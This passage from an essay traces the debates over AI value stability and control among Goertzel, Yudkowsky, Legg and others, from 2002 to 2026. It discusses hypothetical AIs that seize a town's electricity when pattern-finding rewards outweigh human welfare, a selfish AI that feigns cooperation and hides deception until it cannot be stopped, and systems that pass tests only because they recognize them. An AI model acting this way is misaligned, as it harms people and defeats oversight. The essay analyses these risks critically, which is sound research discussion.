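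Goertzel was also too quick to call Friendliness concrete. In June 2002, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4, in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, that he had once based his morality on appreciating life, truth and joy, but now saw freedom as the central good. He held that people may legitimately disagree about the value of life, and that if someone says they want to die, their wish should count for more than his own view. Respecting what each individual wants is a very abstract aim, perhaps more abstract than Goertzel's "preserve life", and it could apply to minds of any kind. If abstractness made a value durable, this version of Friendliness would have a good claim to the top position.

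### Does an abstract value last longer?

The best reason for Goertzel's view is probably that abstract values might survive self-revision better than concrete ones, even if goals are not arranged like concepts. An AI that revises its theory of physics may have to abandon a goal defined in terms of particular objects, but the goal "create new patterns" will still make sense to it.

However, a value can last without controlling very much. The cultures in Goertzel's examples kept the same basic values for thousands of years while their rules about killing, sex and children changed enormously. If an AI's values changed in the same way, "value life" might survive every revision while "be good to humans", the value humans most need the AI to keep, came and went at a less stable level of the hierarchy. Goertzel wrote that for an AI that valued life, concern for humans might have the same status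 that concern for cows has for people.

The tendency towards a dual network, if it exists, might explain why some abstract value ends up at the top, but not which one, since the same structure can serve opposite goals.

Goertzel also treats easy values as abstract ones, but the two groups do not match. He thought a program could easily recognize its own health, and a limit on memory use is certainly easy to program, but that limit is one of the most concrete goals on his list. The idea of life is far more abstract, and it was one of his hard values. The easy values have in common that a programmer can specify how to measure them. This could make them more durable, because a fixed formula depends less on the rest of the mind's concepts than a word such as "happiness" does. But that would be an argument for values that are easy to measure, which are not always the ones people care about.

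### New patterns against human welfare

Consider an AI that can take over a town's electricity and use it for computing. Suppose that it scores one point for each new pattern it finds in a day and 10,000 points if the town is doing well. With its own power supply it finds 100 patterns a day, and with the town's it would find 1,000. Later, it rewrites its software and works a hundred times faster. (The numbers are illustrative, and Goertzel gave no rule for weighing one value against another.)

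| | Leaves the power to the town | Takes the power |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 | 1,000 |
| After the rewrite | 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 | 100,000 |

At first, the AI leaves the town alone. After the rewrite, it takes the power. Its values have not changed, but it has become better at satisfying one of them. Stable values are therefore not enough to make an AI safe if some of them can outweigh human welfare.

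The result is worse if the AI cares about people only because they help it find patterns. Suppose the town's inhabitants supply another 50 patterns a day that the AI would not have found alone. Leaving the power to them then yields 150 points and taking it yields 1,000, so the AI takes it even before the rewrite. A love of patterns can reliably lead to kindness to humans only as long as people are a good source of patterns.

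Goertzel's other easy values offer people limited protection. An AI that valued preserving useful old patterns would have some reason to preserve a town full of people. But Goertzel defines a pattern as a simpler representation of something, so the AI might keep detailed records of the town instead and count many of its patterns as preserved. Valuing diversity would give the AI a reason to keep some people, but not to protect any particular person.

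A builder could prevent this outcome by limiting the reward for new patterns to, say, 5,000 points. After the rewrite, the AI would then score 15,000 for leaving the power and 5,000 for taking it. This works as long as the AI keeps the limit. But choosing a limit that protects people requires a judgement about human welfare, which the builder has to make because nothing in the dual network supplies it.

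Yudkowsky's arrangement gives the right answer more directly. With Friendliness at the top, new patterns have value only if they help people, so no number of them can justify cutting off the town's power. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he discusses a similar case, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computers. He points out that everyone who hears the story sees at once that the AI has behaved badly, and he hoped to build an AI that fully shared the understanding behind that judgement.

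He still had to show that the AI would keep this understanding as it changed. Goertzel's doubts about that remain serious, but they do not make his own ranking of values safe. If Goertzel was right about which values would last, the AI might keep a ranking that puts new patterns before people.

Goertzel thought the values that were easy to wire into an AI should rank above the hard ones. Compassion is hard to wire in because it requires an AI to recognize what others feel, so it ranked below the easy values. Yet he did not want the ranking to produce cruelty. He called compassion a particularly critical value and expected it to be the key to AIs treating humans well. He also acknowledged that the values he wanted would often conflict.

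### Weather, minds and learning on the way

The two men also disagreed about whether anyone could settle such questions in advance. Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) answered on May 3 in *Re: supergoal stability*. Scientists had offered plausible general arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. Goertzel thought intuitions about self-revising minds were just as likely to be wrong, and that the real study of their stability would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

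Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, makes choices. He argued that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as random drift will overlook the forces that make it more than that. In his view, a builder had failed if the finished AI looked like a self-modifying goal system following some complex dynamic rather than a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself.

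He was right that a mind may notice its mistakes and correct them. But it chooses using the values and judgement it has at the time. If these are slightly wrong, it may use its intelligence to pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Whether it corrects itself or drifts further depends on how it was designed, and neither man could yet point to a working example.

Goertzel's caution also counts against his own essay. He wrote there that no scientific framework existed for estimating how likely Friendliness was to fail under self-revision, but he intuitively judged the probability to be "extremely high". If general arguments about stability are as unreliable as he told Yudkowsky, then his argument that a dual network of values would last is unreliable too.

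He concluded that in practice, builders would learn about AI morality by raising young AIs. Yudkowsky objected that they might learn the wrong thing without noticing. In a later exchange, he imagined a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence will grow only gradually. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its interests. While the AI is weak and depends on its teacher, this is true, so it behaves well and every observation seems to confirm the programmer's theory. Once the AI is much more intelligent than people, cooperation no longer serves its interests, and it has learned enough about deception to hide the change until nobody can stop it.

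Goertzel accepted that this could happen but had seen no basis for estimating how likely it was. He was open to the idea that builders needed a systematic theory of AI morality to proceed safely, but he was not yet convinced, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to formulate one. He expected to learn more from experiments than from theory alone. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was circular, because builders without a theory could not tell whether they needed one. But he admitted that his strongest conclusions rested on unpublished theory, so Goertzel could not check them.

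A teacher who suspected that Novamente cared only about the pleasure signal could still test this by stopping the signal and seeing whether the system kept seeking out happy people. The test would be informative with a simple system, but less so with one that could recognize a test and had a reason to pass it.

Learning on the way is also much safer if there is plenty of time. In October 2000, Yudkowsky noted that Goertzel imagined an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that the growth would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that case. Designing for fast growth was a modest request, because unnecessary precautions would take some time and effort, while missing ones might be impossible to add later. By May 2003, Goertzel considered the speed of this growth the most important division in the debate, according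 to a message quoted in Hibbard's *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

In the 2002 essay, Goertzel asked whether an AI would keep its original values after revising itself so often that people could no longer control or understand it, and answered that this was "anybody's guess". His own guess was that the easy values, such as valuing new patterns, were more likely to survive than the hard ones, such as valuing people. He thought the hard values had "at least a prayer" if they belonged to a sound network with suitable values above them.

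## How the builders' views on control developed, 2003 to 2026

After 2002, Goertzel still believed that nobody could program human values directly into a self-organizing mind, and he began to work out how to teach them instead. Two of his former Webmind colleagues approached the problem differently. Pei Wang continued to develop NARS and treated an AI's motives as a product of its experience. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked whether anyone could prove that a powerful AI was safe.

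### Teaching by example

Goertzel wrote his first detailed proposal with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente. *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2007) discusses how people should treat the first machines with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence about as broad as a person's. Bugaj and Goertzel start from the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics fail this test because one of them makes robots obey people, who would not accept such a law for themselves.

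The Novamente system relied heavily on imitation, so Bugaj and Goertzel expected it to copy what its teachers did, including any hypocrisy. They proposed five aims for both the teachers and the machine:

- Act in ways you would be happy for others to copy in similar circumstances.
- Act so that others can understand your principles.
- Don't expect anyone to follow a principle without having seen many examples of it.
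- Follow principles that you would accept as universal laws.
- Keep your principles roughly consistent with one another.

These aims can conflict. For example, a parent who followed only principles that a two-year-old could understand would be a bad parent. Bugaj and Goertzel therefore thought a mind must balance the aims case by case, using everything else it knows.

They also tried to spell out the rule "I will not harm humans". They had to add clauses about stopping attackers and choosing sides, and even the longer version could be abused, since people have committed genocide in the name of humanity's greater good. They concluded that an AI needs a large network of considerations, which it can acquire only by living among people.

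The builders argued that fixed rules would not last, because any learning system soon moves away from its initial state. But the same argument applies to a system that has learned good behaviour and goes on learning. They answered that a mind would have little reason to abandon an ethics it found convincing. That may be true of a mind not much more capable than its teachers, but a far more capable mind may see flaws in arguments that once convinced it.

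Bugaj and Goertzel wrote that only a "truly irresponsible" team would release an AGI without first training a version with capped intelligence. They doubted the cap would hold forever, because an intelligent program could learn to use a compiler and rewrite its own code as a human programmer would. They also feared that an AI held under rigid constraints might rebel like an oppressed teenager. In 2000, Goertzel had expected programs to be less aggressive than people, but an AI that learns by copying people loses some of that advantage.

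Wang reached a similar view through the design of NARS. People give NARS its first goals, and it derives others as means to achieve them. Because its knowledge is always incomplete, a derived goal may not serve the original one, yet can still compete with it for the system's attention. A person may likewise start saving money for a house and end up caring mostly about the money. Wang argued that designers can choose an AI's first goals but cannot fix its later ones, so its behaviour will depend largely on its education.

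No belief in NARS ever becomes certain, so a teacher can always correct what the system has learned, but a later teacher can also undo a good lesson.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (August 2007), Yudkowsky objected to treating "emergence", a word that Goertzel's theory relied on, as an explanation in itself. He accepted that complicated things arise from simpler ones, but argued that being told intelligence is an emergent product of neurons doesn't help anyone make new predictions. He suggested deleting the word from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether anything changed.

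Minsky had made much the same complaint about "holistic". Goertzel's definition of emergence partly answers it, because the definition allows a claim of emergence to be false. If someone combines two things and finds no new patterns, nothing has emerged.

But the definition only helps someone who already has the combination to examine, so it doesn't predict which patterns will appear. This matters for values because "kindness will emerge from a good upbringing" is a prediction, and a builder needs some reason to expect kindness rather than good behavior only while the teacher is watching.

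Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who later wrote an article with Goertzel on an intelligence explosion, thought that such reasons would be hard to find by analysis. In *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), he pointed out that systems whose parts interact, adapt and remember often behave in regular ways that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. The parts of a mind do all three. If minds are like other such systems, an engineer can't start with the desired behaviour and calculate which mechanisms will produce it. Loosemore concluded that researchers should stay close to what they know of human thought, build many variations, and measure what each one does.

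Loosemore thought reliable motives were still possible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he discusses the familiar story of an AI that is supposed to make people happy and does it by drugging them. He thought this could happen only in a machine that followed one explicit goal and never doubted its own conclusions. He preferred a design in which a huge number of weak considerations jointly shape each decision, so that no single mistake can determine the outcome.

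A simple calculation shows the appeal of this idea. Suppose each consideration favours the right action 60% of the time, independently of the others. A machine that relies on one consideration goes wrong 40% of the time. A machine that follows the majority of 101 goes wrong about 2% of the time, and one that follows the majority of 1,001 goes wrong less than once in a billion decisions. (The numbers are illustrative, not Loosemore's.) So a designer might be able to trust the whole system's behaviour without being able to trace how each part contributes.

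The weak point is the word "independently", because considerations that all come from the same teacher or text may share an error, and adding more of them won't help. Rob Bensinger's *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) raises another objection. A very intelligent AI would probably understand that its makers did not want to be drugged, but it would act on this only if it already cared what they wanted. Loosemore's design might keep that concern stable, but someone would still have to build it in.

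### What Legg tried to prove

In 2006, Legg tried to determine mathematically whether an AI could be proved safe. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog post from 2016, describes how he sketched a proof that it could not, and how the sketch turned out to be unsound. In a comment on the post, a reader reconstructs the main idea as follows. Proving that an AI was both powerful and safe would require proving that it was powerful, which is impossible for reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

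The reader also points out the gap, which is that a mathematician could prove that the AI is safe if it is powerful, without proving that it is powerful. Programmers already do something similar on a small scale, since they can prove that a program never deletes a file even if they haven't proved that it gives correct answers.

Legg did prove a related result about prediction and included it in his doctoral thesis. For any program that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and prints the opposite of each prediction. The first program is wrong about every digit of that sequence, yet the second is only slightly longer than the first. A simple predictor therefore fails on some fairly simple sequences, and a program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that complexity itself.

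The connection with Gödel comes from Gregory Chaitin's proof that any consistent system of mathematical axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular program is complex. A very powerful predictor must be complex, so proving that a particular program is one would require proving complexity beyond that limit. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors exist but mathematicians can't discover them by analysis alone.

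This is a problem for anyone hoping to grow a mind from a small, elegant seed, but perhaps not a serious one. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* quotes Legg as tracing the difficulty to sequences that take an extreme amount of computation to produce. A mind on Earth might do very well without ever having to predict such a sequence.

By 2009, Legg was thinking about institutions as well as proofs. The forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes him criticizing the Singularity Institute because it seemed to him to be betting everything on one provably correct design. He thought this "spells almost certain failure" and wanted the institute to work more like an investor, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

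Legg took the danger seriously. On October 31 that year, he ended a talk in London with a slide about the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) devoted a report to it, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In an interview two years later, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely it was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he said it might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

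### A goal kept apart from the mind

In March 2010, Goertzel made his own attempt at guaranteed stability in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a blog post about how an AGI could keep its first goals while improving itself beyond its makers' understanding. He called such a system "steadfast", a term he preferred to Yudkowsky's "provably Friendly". The terms differ in meaning because a steadfast AI would keep a bad goal as firmly as a good one.

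In Goertzel's design, called GOLEM, one component scores possible outcomes against the original goal. Others search for better programs to run the system, test them against the system's record of past events, and install a new one if its predicted score is higher. In the basic version, the scoring component stays the same while the programs around it change.

This separation is very unlike the psynet model, in which a goal gets its meaning from the same shifting network that pursues it. To make a goal last, Goertzel took it out of the self-organizing part of the mind. But he thought GOLEM would need far too much computing power to be practical.

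Goertzel was building OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began in 2008 with code from Novamente. The Singularity Institute helped pay for its start, and for a while he held the title of its director of research. By 2010 the relationship had cooled, and some of the institute's supporters were writing on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought it would kill everyone if it succeeded.

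He replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, republished. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel could find no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from four claims:

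1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with values roughly like ours could quickly move away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. Without a proof of safety, such a rapid rise would probably leave an AI that did not respect people's right to exist.

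He found the first claim plausible but doubted the other three. He wrote that human values had changed throughout history without collapsing, and he expected machines to approach human intelligence gradually. He later added that the first claim was irrelevant because nobody planned to build a random mind.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists may revise the laws that a proof depends on, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. His work on minds gave him a third reason, the suspicion that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power must have some "fundamental unpredictability".

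The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a chaotic system can still be certain to stay within a boundary. The logistic map, for example, is unpredictable, yet anyone can prove that a path starting between 0 and 1 always stays there. His second reason is the harder problem, because nobody can write down the boundary that separates good treatment of people from bad.

Goertzel proposed that researchers study the behavior of simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity would then choose what to do next, and the IEET copy includes a pause in AGI development among the options. This plan works only if the early systems stay weak enough to study safely and resemble the later ones closely enough for some of the findings to apply.

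### Goals too stupid to keep

Goertzel defended these views in a 2012 exchange of messages with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he admits that his definition of intelligence leaves something out. By his definition, a system that could rearrange every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse would be extremely intelligent, though the goal seemed plainly stupid to him.

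Muehlhauser asked why the machine would give up that goal when doing so would be a mistake by its own standards. Goertzel replied that such a machine might not exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so much of what a real mind does probably comes from processes that no goal directs. These processes interact with the world in complicated ways and may gradually move the mind away from its original goal. He had a "strong intuition" that a mind would drift away from stupid goals in particular.

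This argument still relies partly on the psynet model, because it requires a mind whose explicit goals don't govern everything in it. But drift protects human values poorly, since unplanned processes that can wear away the wish to make Mickey Mouse pictures might also wear away the wish to be kind. Goertzel needs drift to have a direction, and calling the Mickey Mouse goal "out of sync with the Cosmos" doesn't explain why drift would have one.

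In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's recent argument that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel said that what is possible in principle matters little. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and goals are closely connected in practice, so some combinations are much more likely than others. For example, he thought a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic. One reader replied that some people already devote their lives to pi, and that studying it leads into statistics, computer design and much else.

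The Interdependency Thesis may well be true, and Bostrom's claim doesn't contradict it. But the thesis would reassure people only if the likely combinations of intelligence and goals included high intelligence with concern for human beings, and Goertzel gave no evidence that they did.

Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the scary idea to his satisfaction. Goertzel, in turn, conceded that his belief that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent was a strong intuition, and that he could show only that it was plausible. He observed that people can often start a project on an intuition but can rarely use one to stop someone else's. That is a fair description of how societies work, but it isn't evidence that starting such a project is safe.

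### Improving the odds

That February, Goertzel had also published his fullest advice to builders, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt start by saying that no method can guarantee a friendly AGI. They call the remaining risk "irreducible" and don't estimate how much their advice would lower it.

Some of the advice extends the 2007 essay. A system should have several kinds of ethical knowledge, because people do. It might remember how a similar case turned out, sense what someone else is feeling, reason from principles, or act well out of habit. Teachers should match their lessons to the system's stage of development, since an AI that hasn't yet learned to share will understand little of a lecture on justice.

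Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have a few explicit, stable top goals, derive its other goals from these, and devote a large share of its activity to them. The rest of its activity could be spontaneous. They departed from the human model because people drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and misjudge which ones they are pursuing, and because people with great power often abuse it.

They suggested protecting a top goal by embedding it in a network of related concepts, which might still guide the system in much the same way if the goal were removed. Jane's beliefs had protected one another similarly. A bad goal protected this way would be just as hard to remove as a good one.

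OpenCog's own goals were much simpler at this stage. Its characters in virtual worlds had demands for energy, for certainty (which made them explore) and for company. Goertzel and Pitt admit that nobody had chosen these to promote friendliness. The developers were still finding out how such demands affect one another.

The remaining advice concerns an AGI's relations with others. An AGI should consult people and other AGIs as it rewrites itself, even if this slows it down. It should learn from a wide range of people over the Internet, which Goertzel still saw as the beginnings of a global brain. It should also belong to a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong.

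In 2000, Goertzel had worried that selfish Webminds would hide their selfishness from a community of this kind. The new paper's answer was that AGIs should be able to read much of one another's minds. This would be fairly easy if they all stored their knowledge as explicit logic, but OpenCog stored only part of its knowledge that way. The project had designed a translation system called Psynese but not built it. The paper also conceded that a community offers no protection against a member that suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest.

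The community would need some account of what people want. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Goertzel preferred to have people do this themselves, with the help of new technology. He and Joel Pitt used as a model the meetings in which political opponents in South Africa explored possible futures together as apartheid was ending. The aim was a blend of views in which everyone could recognize enough of their own. They thought this would be easier than programming a machine to extrapolate human wishes. But it is much harder to tell whether eight billion people recognize their views in such a blend than to notice when a negotiator in a room has lost out.

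### What remained in the software

The psynet model survives in Goertzel's later systems partly as machinery and partly as a theory about what the machinery should produce.

| Feature of Webmind | Novamente and OpenCog | OpenCog Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and links | Kept, as "atoms" in a shared store called the Atomspace | Kept, in an Atomspace spread over many machines |
| Nodes that act for themselves | Dropped; separate programs act on the atoms | Partly restored; programs are stored as atoms and can rewrite other atoms |
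| Importance that spreads through the network | Kept, as a kind of currency that atoms earn and spend | Kept in the design |
| Reasoning with uncertain links | Kept, as Probabilistic Logic Networks | Kept in the design |
| Evolution of new procedures | Kept, as a method for evolving small programs | Kept in the design |

The biggest change, shown in the second row, was that the atoms in Novamente and OpenCog were mostly data, unlike magicians. A fairly small set of programs did the reasoning, learning and forgetting. This made the software easier to manage, but it moved much of the activity out of the population that was supposed to organize itself.

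Hyperon, a complete redesign of OpenCog, partly returns to an earlier approach of Goertzel's. Goertzel and his colleagues described it in a 2023 paper, *OpenCog Hyperon*, and released an early version the following year. Its programming language, MeTTa, lets a program find patterns in the Atomspace and replace them with new structures, including new programs. Goertzel's small Haskell system tried to do something close to this in 1994, but Hyperon has far more computing power and already includes specialized methods for reasoning and learning.

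Other parts of the theory became expectations about how the whole system would behave. Goertzel and Pitt mention "maps", habitual patterns of activity that hold a system's implicit goals, which exist alongside its explicit ones. Maps resemble the self-producing groups of the 1990s. They could make the system's goals harder to check, because an inspector could read the explicit goals in the Atomspace but would have to infer the implicit ones from how the system behaved over time.

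The projects also relied less on growing a mind from a seed. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in 2012 that OpenCog's designers had implemented perhaps half of the design and expected the finished program to be like an "idiot savant" child. It would still have to learn about the world and itself, but it would start with a mind that people had largely assembled by hand.

### From self-organization to decentralization

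Goertzel's later arguments about risk return to self-organization. In *Superintelligence*, an article on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture every advanced AI as a reward maximizer. He prefers a theory by David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as an open-ended process in which a system keeps reorganizing itself together with its surroundings. On this view, the paperclip maximizer and similar scenarios are risks of one particular way of building AI.

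This is a reasonable point about design, but it doesn't make the alternative safe, since a mind that keeps outgrowing its goals may outgrow good ones too. Companies also often train their systems to earn rewards, so a danger specific to reward maximizers would still matter in practice.

Goertzel also increasingly based his arguments on who would control the technology. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a network on which programs from different developers can offer services to one another without a single company in charge. He hoped Hyperon would eventually run on such networks. He favored them for political reasons, having long distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. In 2012 he and Pitt warned that even a well-meaning elite might lose its AI to a defector or to force. They also thought open code would let more people find its flaws, though they accepted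 that terrorists could copy it.

In October 2025, Goertzel responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In his essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its builders to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety first. Goertzel repeats his view that intelligence in practice is not separate from experience and values, and that an AGI's character will depend on how people build, teach and use it. He also argues that developers should spread control widely.

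Of these reasons, only his doubts about proofs and his belief that minds outgrow simple goals depend on the psynet model, because both rest on self-organization. His case for upbringing would still hold if the model were wrong, since an AI that learned by adjusting its connection strengths could also need good teachers. The case for decentralization concerns which people can be trusted with power, so it doesn't depend on any theory of mind.

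Decentralization revives a problem from the Webmind years. In 2000, Goertzel had seen no way for a central authority to keep selfish Webminds out. He now counted the lack of such an authority as protection against a tyrant or a reckless company, but it also makes it harder to keep out an AI that profits from being selfish.

Legg moved towards using several layers of protection inside one company. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later, he and many colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which proposes training models to behave well, and also monitoring them and limiting access in case the training fails. This approach doesn't require a proof that the model is safe, but someone must be able to watch the system and restrict what it does, which is easier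 for a company with its own computers than for an open network.

Goertzel has usually opposed calls to slow down. In 2012, he and Pitt predicted that governments would fail to ban AGI because it would be too useful, too hard to define and too easy to develop in secret. Their ninth recommendation was to develop it sooner, before people who cared less about ethics had the tools to do it by brute force. In 2023, when thousands of people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful language models, Goertzel told the news agency AFP that he disagreed, because such models could not become human-level general intelligences. That argument is much weaker now that the models have improved.

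His 2010 plan had left more room for a pause after people had studied the early systems. But if those systems were running on thousands of independent computers by then, stopping would require nearly all the computers' owners to agree.
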